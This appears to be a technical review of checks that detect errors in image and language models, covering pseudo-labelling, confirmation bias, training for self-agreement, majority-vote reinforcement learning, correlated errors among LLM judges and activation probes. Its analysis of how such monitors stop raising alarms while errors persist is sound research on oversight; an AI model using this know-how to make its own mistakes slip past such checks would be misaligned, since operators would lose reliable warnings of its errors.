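A rare class can be a problem even when every image belongs to a known class. Suppose 1,000 unlabelled photographs show 950 dogs and 50 wolves, and the pseudo-labels are wrong on 19 dogs and 20 wolves. The overall error rate is only 3.9%, but 40% of the wolves have the wrong label. That is more than the third that Wei and colleagues allow in any class, so their guarantee does not apply. When images are chosen at random for labelling, a rare class is also more likely to have few labelled examples or none.

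Sohn and colleagues tested distribution alignment, which corrects a model that predicts some classes too often. It multiplies each class's probability by that class's share of the labelled images, divides by the model's average probability for the class on unlabelled images, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose half the labelled photographs are foxes and half are dogs, but the model gives "fox" an average probability of 0.7 on the unlabelled ones. If the model gives an image 0.6 for fox and 0.4 for dog, the corrected values are 0.39 and 0.61, so the top answer changes to "dog".

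With four labels per class, alignment reduced FixMatch's error rate from 11.38% to 9.47% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.95% to 40.14% on CIFAR-100. Both datasets have equal numbers of every class, so these gains show that alignment corrects a skewed model, but they don't show that it works on skewed data. If 70% of the unlabelled photographs really were foxes, the correction in the example would push correct predictions towards "dog". The labelled images have to reflect the true mix of classes, and a few labels give only a poor estimate of that mix.

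### Confirmation bias

The red dog in the FixMatch example will appear again in later epochs. If the training step made "fox" more likely on its strong views, the network will probably be at least as confident next time, and the wrong pseudo-label will pass the threshold again. Tarvainen and Valpola call this confirmation bias, where a model learns from its own wrong targets and, if those targets have too much weight, stops learning from anything else.

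Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured the effect with a method that uses no consistency penalty. The network saves its probabilities for each unlabelled image and uses them as targets in the next epoch. With 4,000 labels, its error rate was 11.40% on CIFAR-10 and 48.54% on CIFAR-100. The network closely fitted its training targets, including the wrong ones.

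They used mixup to address this, which blends two images and their labels. A blend of 70% fox photograph and 30% dog photograph has a target of 0.7 for fox and 0.3 for dog. Training on these blends makes the network less confident and less able to memorise wrong labels. Mixup reduced the error rate to 7.16% on CIFAR-10 and 41.80% on CIFAR-100.

With only 500 labels on CIFAR-10, mixup alone left an error rate of 32.10%. The network trains on batches of 100 images, and on average only one image in each batch has a true label. Arazo and colleagues therefore set a minimum number of labelled images per batch, repeating them as needed. A minimum of 16 would raise the share of true labels in each batch from 1% to 16%. With this minimum, mixup, dropout and stronger image alterations, pseudo-labelling matched or beat the consistency methods of the time. This shows that a model can learn well from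 its own answers without comparing views, if something else limits its confidence in them.

Mistakes made early in training matter most. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measures confirmation bias by the accuracy of the pseudo-labels at the end of training, and finds that the bias gets worse as labels become scarcer. Adding pseudo-labels from another source, such as a clustering of the images, improved the final model, and adding them earlier helped more.

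The choice of labelled images also has a large effect on accuracy. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with one labelled image per class. With typical examples of each class, the median accuracy was 78%. With the most unusual examples, it was 10%, the same as guessing.

Chance also affects the error rate. With the same 40 labelled images, five runs that differed only in their random starting point had error rates between 5.46% and 13.32%. Identifying the best run takes labelled images that were not used in training. Oliver and colleagues point out that researchers often tune on far more labels than they train on. The standard test on house numbers, for example, uses 1,000 labels for training and about 7,000 for choosing the settings. With only 100 labels for choosing between runs, the measured error rate of a run whose true rate is 10% could fall anywhere between about 4% and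 16%.

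## Does training a model to agree with itself weaken the check?

A view-agreement check relies on wrong answers changing between views more often than right ones. Consistency regularisation penalises every change, whether the answer is right or wrong. The check should therefore flag fewer outputs from a model trained this way, but from that alone the operator cannot tell whether the model makes fewer mistakes or only repeats them more consistently across views.

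Kalita and Singh's inequality implies that a view can flip an answer only if the margin is small relative to the logit displacement. Training can therefore prevent a flip by widening the margin or shrinking the displacement, and both work equally well whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Fewer alarms, with more errors or fewer

Training for agreement can also make a model more accurate. If the model gives the right answer on most views of a photograph, training it to repeat its most common answer corrects the remaining views. Suppose it names the right animal on 70% of the views of one photograph and 40% of the views of another, and gives the same wrong answer on all the other views of each photograph. Once it repeats its most common answer on every view, its accuracy rises to 100% on the first photograph and falls to 0% on the second. If there are three photographs like the first for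 every one like the second, accuracy over all views rises from 62.5% to 75%.

The table below uses invented numbers to show how this can affect a check on 1,000 photographs. Training makes the model's answers agree on 200 of the 250 unstable photographs. The agreed answer is right for 160 of those 200 in the middle column, and for only 60 in the last column.

| | Before training | After, majority mostly right | After, majority mostly wrong |
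|---|---|---|---|
| Right and stable | 700 | 860 | 760 |
| Right but unstable | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong and unstable | 150 | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong and stable | 50 | 90 | 190 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 88% | 78% |
| Errors that raise an alarm | 75% | 25% | 14% |
| Error rate among answers without an alarm | 6.7% | 9.5% | 20% |

Alarms fall from 250 to 50 in both cases, so the operator cannot tell the cases apart by counting alarms. The check gets worse even in the middle column, where the model improves. If reviewers correct every flagged error, 90 wrong answers still go out from the more accurate model, compared with 50 from the old one. The new model needs 200 fewer reviews, and the operator could use those to check stable answers with low confidence. Reviewers would have to find more than 40 of the 90 stable errors for fewer wrong answers to go out than with the old model.

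### Fine-tuning on redrawn charts

Khanbayov and Kurban tried this kind of training on their redrawn charts. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on eight drawings of each of 250 bar, grouped bar, stacked bar, line and scatter charts, then fine-tuned it on its own most common answers, without using the correct answers. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They held out another 100 charts, all of them pie charts or charts with logarithmic axes.

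They did this five times, with three random seeds on one set of charts and one seed on each of two other sets. The table shows how much each run changed the accuracy of the majority answer, in percentage points, and the AUROC of agreement.

| Run | Accuracy, training types | AUROC, training types | Accuracy, held-out types | AUROC, held-out types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, first seed | −6.4 | −0.014 | −27.2 | +0.100 |
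| Set 1, second seed | −4.4 | −0.124 | −18.8 | +0.080 |
| Set 1, third seed | −3.6 | −0.083 | −10.4 | +0.033 |
| Set 2 | −21.2 | −0.052 | −24.0 | +0.009 |
| Set 3 | −10.4 | −0.122 | −18.5 | +0.069 |

In every run, agreement on the held-out types rose while accuracy fell, as in the last column of the invented example. Accuracy from a single drawing also fell on these types, by 8.4 to 18.8 points.

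The AUROC results are less uniform. Agreement became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones on the chart types used for training, but better on the held-out types. However, AUROC and agreement can both rise while the check becomes less useful. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 charts, and 60 of its right answers and 6 of its wrong ones are stable. If the check only separates stable from unstable answers, its AUROC is 0.725. After training, the model is right on 60 charts, and 57 of its right answers and 14 of its wrong ones are stable. AUROC has risen to 0.80 and more answers are stable, but the error rate among the stable answers has risen from 9% to 20%. The higher AUROC on held-out types therefore does not show that stable answers on those types became safer to accept.

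On the held-out types, accuracy fell for both the majority answer and the answer from a single drawing, so the fine-tuning must have replaced some right majorities with wrong ones. Khanbayov and Kurban explain the fall by saying that the training strengthens a majority answer without changing it, which makes wrong majorities firmer. That cannot be the whole explanation, because strengthening alone would leave the majority answer's accuracy the same and raise single-drawing accuracy towards it.

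Bad training labels may have caused some of this damage. Before fine-tuning, the model read only 20% to 32% of scatter plots correctly from a single drawing, so many of its majority labels for them were probably wrong. After fine-tuning, its accuracy on scatter plots fell to between 0% and 6% on two of the three sets and stayed near its starting level on the other. But fine-tuning on only 250 charts might have harmed the model even with correct labels. Khanbayov and Kurban do not report a run trained on the correct answers, which would separate the two explanations.

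Their theory does identify a separate problem with alarm thresholds. Suppose a model gives the right answer on 30% of the views of a chart, one wrong answer on 40% and another on 30%. The more common wrong answer accounts for four sevenths of the wrong answers, so agreement would have to exceed about 57% to rule out such an error. Agreement here is only 40%, so the check raises an alarm. If training increases the more common wrong answer to 90% and leaves 5% for each of the others, agreement exceeds the 57% threshold and the check misses the error. The threshold would now have to be about 95%. An operator who trains a model for agreement should therefore reset the threshold using fresh labels.

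### A related recipe that raised accuracy

Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, report gains from similar training. They make 16 altered versions of a picture and its question, and average the model's probabilities across them at each token to produce an answer. They fine-tune the model on this answer as the pseudo-label, repeat the process with the updated model, and restore the original weights before the next question.

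SmolVLM2-2.2B's mean score on nine benchmarks was 43.8 originally, 48.3 with averaging alone and 50.3 with both averaging and fine-tuning. Averages for groups of benchmarks, calculated from the published scores, show where the gains came from.

| Benchmarks | Original model | Averaging over views | Averaging and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions (COCO) | 9.1 | 16.9 | 35.9 |
| Exact wording required (OCRVQA, GQA) | 0.0 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
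| The other six | 64.2 | 66.6 | 64.9 |

Fine-tuning helped most where the score depends on wording. The caption score measures how much of the wording matches a reference caption. On OCRVQA and GQA, only an exact match counts as correct. The original model scored zero on both, which suggests that it phrased its answers in the wrong form. On the other six benchmarks, fine-tuning removed most of the gain from averaging. Kaya and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can reduce performance on specialised benchmarks where the model already does well.

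The conflict with the chart experiment is therefore smaller than it looks from the headline results. On ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, the 2.2B model scored 76.1 with averaging and 76.7 with fine-tuning. The score of the smallest model in the family, with 256 million parameters, fell from 65.1 to 59.4 with averaging and to 55.1 with fine-tuning.

Several differences could explain the rest. Kaya and colleagues restore the weights after each question, so a wrong pseudo-label can affect only the question it came from. Khanbayov and Kurban kept the changed weights and tested the model on other charts. They also voted on whole answers instead of averaging token probabilities, and used a different model, different images and a different fine-tuning method. Restoring the weights seems the most important difference, since the largest losses occurred on chart types that the training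 had not covered. No experiment has varied these choices one at a time. Kaya and colleagues also measured accuracy, not error detection, so their gains don't show that agreement remained a good warning of errors.

### Language models that learn from majority votes

Developers also train language models on their own majority answers, but they usually get the majority by resampling. In test-time reinforcement learning, the method in *TTRL* (2025), the model answers each unlabelled question many times. Answers that match the most common one earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, so training makes the most common answer more likely. *TTRL* reports that the trained model can become more accurate than the majority vote that supplied its labels. If so, training turned some wrong majorities into right ones, the reverse of what happened on the charts.

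In the preprint *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through this training. They used four sets of mathematics problems and drew 64 answers to each problem for the vote. The accuracy figures in the table are averages over all four sets, while the last two columns cover only one, MATH-500.

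| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Problems degraded | Problems learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.3% | 24.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.3% | 42.3% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

All three models became more accurate, but they learned to solve almost none of the problems they couldn't solve before. Lin and colleagues conclude that the training mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve. They describe the degraded problems as going from correct to incorrect, which seems too strong. Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, which would be impossible if it had stopped solving the 53.8% of problems that degraded. It must still have answered many of them correctly some of the time.

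Lin and colleagues also found that the majority answer to a problem changed often between training steps early in training, then settled. Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting worse at or always getting wrong, the right answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none in the last third of training. On another set, Llama's test accuracy fell after the majorities had settled. Someone tracking only agreement would have seen it improve while wrong answers replaced right ones.

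*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the model rarely recovers because, once a wrong answer wins the vote, the reward makes the model give it more often, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. The same confirmation bias kept the red dog mislabelled in the FixMatch example. Wrong majorities are also much more common on harder questions, where a warning would be most useful.

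*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors that arise because a small sample happened to favour the wrong answer from errors that would remain with unlimited samples. Drawing more answers reduces only the first kind, and the second generally cannot be detected from the model's own answers.

Changes to training can still limit the damage without labels. Lin and colleagues reduced the reward while a majority was unstable, gave a small reward to common minority answers, and skipped some updates on problems whose majority had changed before settling. For Llama, these changes cut the share of degraded problems from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised average accuracy from 24.1% to 29.2%.

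These experiments reward a model for repeating its answer to an unchanged question. Rewarding agreement between its answers to rephrased questions could have a different effect, because a rephrasing may expose mistakes that the model repeats whenever it answers the original wording.

### What happens to confidence

In the preprint *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) measured how training a model on its own answers affects its ability to signal errors. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 general-knowledge questions once each, fine-tuned it on those answers, and repeated this for five rounds. After each round they tested it on the same 600 multiple-choice questions. The evidence is indirect because they trained on single answers instead of majority votes and measured confidence instead of agreement between views.

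The difference between single answers and majority votes matters, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a model answers "fox" with probability 0.6 and "dog" with probability 0.4. Training on "fox" pushes the fox logit up by an amount proportional to 0.4, and training on "dog" pushes it down by an amount proportional to 0.6. If the training answers are random draws from the model, the average push is

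$$0.6\times0.4-0.4\times0.6=0$$

Training on the majority answer raises "fox" by 0.4 every time. Sumit and colleagues use the general form of the first result to argue that training on a model's own samples need not make it more confident. Training on majority labels, however, pushes the model towards greater confidence by design.

Their standard training raised confidence because it excluded unlikely tokens when sampling answers and trained on each answer twice. Accuracy hardly changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, and the AUROC of confidence fell from 0.711 to 0.704, which is within the noise. But accuracy among the most confident fifth of the answers fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, so about 24 of those 120 answers were wrong, up from 16. An operator who accepts only the most confident answers would notice this drop, even though AUROC barely changed.

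Sumit and colleagues could correct most of the overconfidence without labels by dividing all the logits by one number, chosen so that the model's average uncertainty matched that of a calibrated version of the starting model. This cannot repair a view-agreement check, because dividing every logit by the same number leaves the top answer on each view unchanged, and any disagreements between views that training removed do not return.

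Overconfidence after training may also have causes other than wrong majority labels. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with verified correct answers raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The training method matters too. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), the AUROC of Qwen3-4B's confidence was 0.879 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 0.809 after reinforcement learning on the same data.

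When Sohn and colleagues trained an image classifier with FixMatch, about 3.4% of the unlabelled images had a wrong pseudo-label that passed the 0.95 confidence threshold at the end of training. If the network's error rate on the unlabelled images was close to its test error of 4.84%, about 70% of its mistakes had a confidence of at least 0.95. Mildly altered views would probably change few of these predictions. We cannot tell how much of this high confidence FixMatch caused without the same figure for a network trained only on labelled images.

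### Testing with views kept out of training

If a model has been trained to agree with itself, an operator can test it with a kind of view that the training did not use. Whether this helps depends on how training stopped the answer from flipping. In the fox photograph, the original margin was 1.0, and √2 times the displacement was 1.21 for faint noise and 1.85 for a masked patch. Both exceeded the margin, so either view could flip the answer. If training on noisy views reduces the noise figure to 0.40, noise can no longer flip the answer, but a mask still can. If training instead widens the margin to 2.0, neither view can flip it.

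Training on pseudo-labels pushes the probability of one answer towards 1, which tends to widen the margin. New views will therefore probably recover fewer errors after FixMatch or majority-vote training than after training that only brings the outputs for two views closer together. This prediction comes from the inequality, not from an experiment. Khanbayov and Kurban's held-out charts do not test it, because they were new chart types redrawn in the same kinds of style.

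To try the remedy, the operator would keep one kind of view, such as masking, out of training. They would measure its flip rate and those of the views used in training, both before and after training. If masking still changes many answers while the other views change few, it may still help identify unreliable answers. The operator could then use a few hundred labels to check whether the answers that masking changes are still wrong more often than the rest.

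The operator can also keep a copy of the old model and use its alarms to check the new model's answers. In the middle column of the invented example, 40 of the 90 stable errors are on photographs that the old model would have flagged. The old model's 250 alarms would catch 70 of the new model's 120 errors, while the new model's own 50 alarms would catch 30. This requires running both models, and the operator would need labels to find out whether the old alarms still catch the new model's errors.

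## Which wrong answers stay the same in every view, and what finds them?

A view can expose an error only if it changes what caused the error. A model that calls a red dog a fox because of its fur colour repeats the mistake when every view keeps the fur red. Training a model to give the same answer across views can make errors stable, and an attacker can design an input that produces the same wrong answer in every view. Stable errors also arise without such training or an attack, and the cause matters because a remedy for one cause may not work for another.

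### Four causes

The red dog is an example of a misleading cue that remains in every view. In text, the cue may be a passage the operator supplies with the question. Suppose the passage describes Sydney at length as Australia's largest city, and the model answers that Sydney is the capital. Paraphrasing the question leaves the passage unchanged, so the answer may well stay the same. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests for this by removing the passage and comparing the probabilities the model then gives the right and wrong answers. If the right answer now has a much higher probability than the wrong one, the passage caused the error.

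Skewed class frequencies in the training data can also make a model give the same wrong answer in every view. A model trained on 950 pictures of dogs and 50 of wolves tends to answer "dog" whenever a picture is ambiguous, and it has the same tendency on every crop.

A model can also learn a false belief from its data. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) asked two models to choose a drug for a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. When they shuffled the answer options, Llama3-8B picked different drugs. Llama3-8B-Instruct picked tetracycline every time, although tetracycline has known risks in pregnancy and amoxicillin was among the options. Comparing views would therefore expose Llama3-8B's error but miss the one Llama3-8B-Instruct repeated.

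How common such errors are depends on the questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Pythia-12B was right about 20% of the time and changed its choice on about 20% of questions when the prompt varied. It therefore gave the same answer every time on about 80% of the questions. At most 20% of the questions could have had a fixed right answer, so at least 60% had a fixed wrong one, which is three quarters of its errors. On the medical questions in Med-HALT, it was right 28% of the time but changed its choice on 50% of questions. By the same calculation, at least 30% of its errors there were stable. Pythia-12B is an old and weak model, so these shares are no guide to current models.

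Finally, the input may not contain enough information to determine the answer. Suppose two diseases look identical on a certain kind of scan, and 70% of patients with that appearance have disease A. The best possible model answers "A" for all of them and is wrong for 30%. Altering the scan adds no information, so the answer stays the same in every view. Confidence does help here, because a well-calibrated model gives these answers a probability of only 0.7, so an operator can send them for review.

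Stability alone doesn't show which cause produced an error. *When the Wrong Key Wins* does not treat a repeated error as evidence of wrong knowledge, and Ganesh and colleagues call such errors "prompt-agnostic" to avoid claims about what a model knows.

### A rare class in the retinal scans

The retinal scans that Kalita and Singh used show how skewed class frequencies produce errors that stay the same in every view. Each scan belongs to one of four classes: normal, drusen (deposits under the retina), and two diseases that cause swelling or abnormal blood vessels. Drusen make up 8% of the training scans and normal eyes 47%, but the test set has 250 scans of each class.

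The frozen ResNet-18 had 62.9% accuracy and 91.3% label stability, but it recognised only about 30 of the 250 drusen scans (12%). The 220 it missed made up roughly 59% of its 371 errors. Its wrong answers on drusen scans were as stable as its other wrong answers, so comparing views would not have distinguished them from its other errors.

A classifier trained on these data learns to favour the common classes when a scan is ambiguous, which is sensible as long as the class frequencies stay the same. Suppose a scan's appearance is three times as common among eyes with drusen as among normal eyes. Normal eyes were 5.9 times as common in training, so the odds are about two to one in favour of "normal". If the two classes were equally common, the odds would be three to one in favour of "drusen". In an ideal classifier, the training frequencies add log 5.9, or 1.77, to the normal logit relative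 to the drusen logit. The amount is the same for every view, because altering a scan doesn't change the training frequencies.

If the operator knows the class frequencies in the new data, they can remove this bias without retraining. For each class *c*, with frequency $\pi_c$, they adjust the logit:

$$z'_c = z_c + \log\frac{\pi_c^{\text{new}}}{\pi_c^{\text{train}}}$$

On the balanced test set, this raises the drusen logit by 1.14 and lowers the normal logit by 0.64. Together, the two changes cancel the 1.77, apart from rounding.

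Kalita and Singh measured the effect as a model's accuracy minus its average consistency score. For the frozen ResNet-18, this gap was 0.629 − 0.930 = −0.301. Over 33 runs with various networks and training methods, it averaged −0.264. Correcting the frequencies shrank the gap by about 40%, to −0.162, and raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%.

That correction used the true test frequencies, which an operator may not know. Kalita and Singh also estimated them from the unlabelled scans, using expectation-maximisation. This method corrects the model's probabilities with a first guess at the frequencies, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats. With these estimates, the gap moved only to −0.224, a recovery of about 15%.

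The gap is the average instability minus the error rate, so it measures stable errors only indirectly. A model whose right answers often change between views can have a gap near zero and still make many stable errors.

Features learned from ordinary photographs may suit retinal scans badly and so contribute to the gap, but they can't be the whole explanation. A ResNet-18 trained only on retinal scans also had a gap, of −0.206. When Kalita and Singh compared it with the frozen network at a point in training where both had about the same accuracy, its gap was slightly larger (−0.331 against −0.308).

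To test whether skewed frequencies alone can cause stable errors, Kalita and Singh removed most of the birds and cats from the CIFAR-10 training images for a frozen ResNet-18. They then tested it on equal numbers of every class.

| Bird and cat images kept | Accuracy | Birds and cats recognised | Bird and cat answers kept across views | Gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.3% | 77% | 87% | −0.060 | −0.060 |
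| 10% | 82.1% | 48% | 81% | −0.101 | −0.070 |
| 2% | 74.9% | 9% | 82% | −0.175 | −0.083 |

With 2% of the images left, the model recognised only 9% of birds and cats, but its answers on them were just five percentage points less stable. Correcting the class frequencies removed 80% of the gap that the skew added. The correction removed much less on the retinal scans, and Kalita and Singh describe the remainder but don't explain it. Frozen networks had a gap of about −0.10 to −0.13 even on scans with the same class frequencies as the training data.

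An operator can look for this kind of error without labels by counting how often the model gives each answer. If a clinic usually finds drusen in one scan in four and the model reports them in one in thirty, something is wrong, even if the model's answers stay the same in every view.

### Errors that survive resampling

Language models also repeat some errors when they are asked a question many times in the same words. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. For each question a model got wrong, they sampled 15 more answers, and they called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. The share of errors that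 resampling cannot expose therefore grew with model size.

They then tested several scores separately on self-consistent errors and on other errors. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled answers to recognise errors using a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

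| Score | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe trained on another dataset | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on SciQ, plus a second model's activations | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The 0.46 for semantic entropy follows largely from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. If all the draws mean the same, the entropy is zero or close to it, which is the best possible score, so right answers can at most tie with these errors. For example, if every self-consistent error and 92% of the right answers had zero entropy, the AUROC would be half of 0.92, or 0.46. The fall in the other scores is more informative, although token probability also tends to be high when a model keeps giving the same answer.

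In the preprint *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the real difficulty from this circularity. They drew three answers per question from each of four models and counted an error as repeated if at least two of the three matched. One model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, but the right answer was football. Disagreement between the draws had an AUROC 0.35 to 0.46 lower on repeated errors than on other errors. When they kept the same two groups but scored each question by how much the full responses differed in wording or meaning, the difference in AUROC shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29.

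Those measures still compare the same three responses, so some circularity may remain. A stricter test used two diffusion language models, which write an answer by filling in masked words over many steps. The researchers tried to recognise errors from the steps behind a single answer, without using the other two. Repeated errors were still harder to find, though the difference was clear for only one model and appeared in just one of three datasets for the other. Detection of repeated errors was still better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79.

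None of these experiments altered the input, so the number of self-consistent errors is not the number of stable errors across views.

### Views that carry different evidence

To expose a misleading cue, the operator needs a view that leaves it out or draws on other evidence, such as a sonar reading alongside a camera image. When a question comes with a passage, the operator can ask it again without the passage. But a changed answer is weak evidence of an error, since people often supply passages for questions the model can't answer correctly without them.

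Another approach is to ask separately about the facts behind the answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two candidates, then asked one question whose answer ruled out the wrong candidate and another whose answer confirmed the right one. A Claude model on a low setting answered both questions correctly for 76% of the items, but still chose the wrong candidate on 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of its errors.

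An operator could use this as a check without labels by asking the model separately whether each candidate fits the decisive fact, then flagging the output when the replies contradict the model's choice. If the model answered as it did in the experiment, about 61% of its errors would produce a contradiction. The operator would still have to measure how many right answers also produce one. The experiment didn't establish that these errors were stable under paraphrasing, so the figure shows only that separate questions can bring out evidence that the combined question doesn't.

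A check can also alter the input so that the right answer changes. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) turns a model's written reasoning into a small program, changes a number in the question and tests whether the program predicts the model's new answer. Of 579 wrong pieces of reasoning, 95 (16%) passed. Suppose a model is asked how many pencils are in 12 boxes of 5, and it adds the numbers instead of multiplying them. It answers 17, and with 13 boxes it answers 18. The program also adds them, so it correctly predicts the model's answer of 18, and the wrong reasoning passes the check.

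A metamorphic relation would catch this error. Doubling the number of boxes should double the total, but the model's answer goes from 17 to 29. A model that always reported half the true total would still pass, answering 30 and then 60. The test also can't be used on every question, since 29% of those in *Detection Is Not Enough* had no important number that could safely be changed.

### Asking a second model

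Two models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Darshan and colleagues also found that the stability of an error depends on the model. Of the 347 questions that both of their diffusion models got wrong, one model repeated its error on 248, and the other repeated its error on only 67 of those 248.

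Consulting different models can also work better than resampling one. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), also a preprint, four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each answered every problem once. Liu used their most common answer to choose among 12 solutions that one of the models had written. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, this method chose a correct solution for 57%, compared with 37% for the most common answer among the 12 solutions.

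The panel cannot detect an error that all its members share. Liu found no such errors on the competition problems, but the whole panel gave the same wrong answer on 3% of graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 14% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. These shared errors made up about a quarter of the panel's errors on MMLU-Pro. The panel was right on only 46% of MMLU-Pro questions, which is surprisingly low for these models, so the exact shares may not hold under other settings.

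Larger comparisons give more reason for caution. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

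*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting did not reveal which one.

These results are compatible with the 9.6% because they measure different things. Suppose one model makes 100 self-consistent errors, and a second model is also wrong on 40 of those questions. If the second model's wrong answer matches the first's 60% of the time, the two share 24 errors, or fewer if the second model must also repeat its answer on every draw. Tan and colleagues also let the models answer in their own words, which allows a wider range of wrong answers than a multiple-choice test. Their figure comes from one pair of models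 released in 2024, and it is probably too optimistic for today's most accurate models.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026, preprint) tested newer models as judges that decide which of two replies is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91% to 93% of one set of 400 pairs, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a smaller open one. The next table uses these correlations and average accuracies to show what a second judge would catch if the first was right 92% of the time.

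| Second judge | Accuracy | Error correlation | First judge's errors contradicted | Decisions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 92% | 0.56 | 40% | 6% |
| A smaller open model | 66% | 0.07 | 55% | 35% |

Another leading model contradicts 40% of the first judge's errors, but would contradict 92% if the two models' errors were independent. The smaller model contradicts more of the first judge's errors because its own errors are less related to them. But it is also wrong far more often, so only about one in eight of its disagreements with the first judge would expose an error by that judge, compared with half of the other leading model's disagreements.

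Some of the correlation could come from wrong labels. If the reference answer is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues replaced up to 10% of the labels with wrong ones for a group of ten smaller judges, and the correlation hardly changed. The effect could be larger for accurate judges, because wrong labels would account for a greater share of their few apparent errors.

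Forecasts show a stronger correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecast is wrong in the same direction, so part of any such correlation comes from the event rather than a shared false belief. But this affects human forecasters too, so it doesn't easily explain why the correlation is higher between models.

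For image classifiers, the second model doesn't have to do the same task. In *Great Models Think Alike*, Deng, Xiong and Hooi (2023) compared a classifier with a foundation model. For each new image, they found the training images that each model represented as most similar to it. The more the two lists overlapped, the more often the classifier was right. Combining the overlap with the classifier's confidence improved error detection on several datasets, including ImageNet. Measuring the overlap takes no labels, but they used a labelled validation set to combine it with confidence. The results cover errors in general, so they don't show how many stable errors the method finds.

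### Reading the activations

In the tests by Tan and colleagues, probes detected self-consistent errors better than any score that needed no training. The probes still did worse on these errors than on others, and worse again when the training questions came from a different dataset. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) may explain why. It finds that a model's activations reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned, not whether it is true, so a learned falsehood would produce activations similar to those for a learned fact.

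Tan and colleagues found that a second model's activations helped detect self-consistent errors. They gave the question and the first model's answer to the second model and trained a probe on its activations. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers on SciQ, a probe on Qwen's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825 on these errors, while a probe on Llama 3.1 70B's activations alone reached 0.874. Combining the two gave 0.879. An operator could therefore use an open model to check the answers of a commercial model whose activations are not available.

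A probe's high scores can be misleading, because the activations also contain information about the question. If most wrong answers concern events of 2025, a probe can score well by detecting the year. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares each probe with a simple classifier that uses only features of the question, such as its length, subject and keywords. Only the probe's improvement over that classifier counts as evidence about the model's internal state. Tan and colleagues tested their probes on a second dataset, which guards against some of these shortcuts, but they did not report this comparison.

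Probes also need labelled examples of the errors they are supposed to find. If 6% of the answers that pass a view check are wrong, collecting 100 stable errors takes about 1,700 labels.

### Auditing the answers that raised no alarm

A labelled audit works whatever the cause of the errors. The operator draws a random sample of the answers that passed the check and has people find the right answers without seeing the model's. Suppose they audit 300 answers and find no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. It falls to 5% when

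$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

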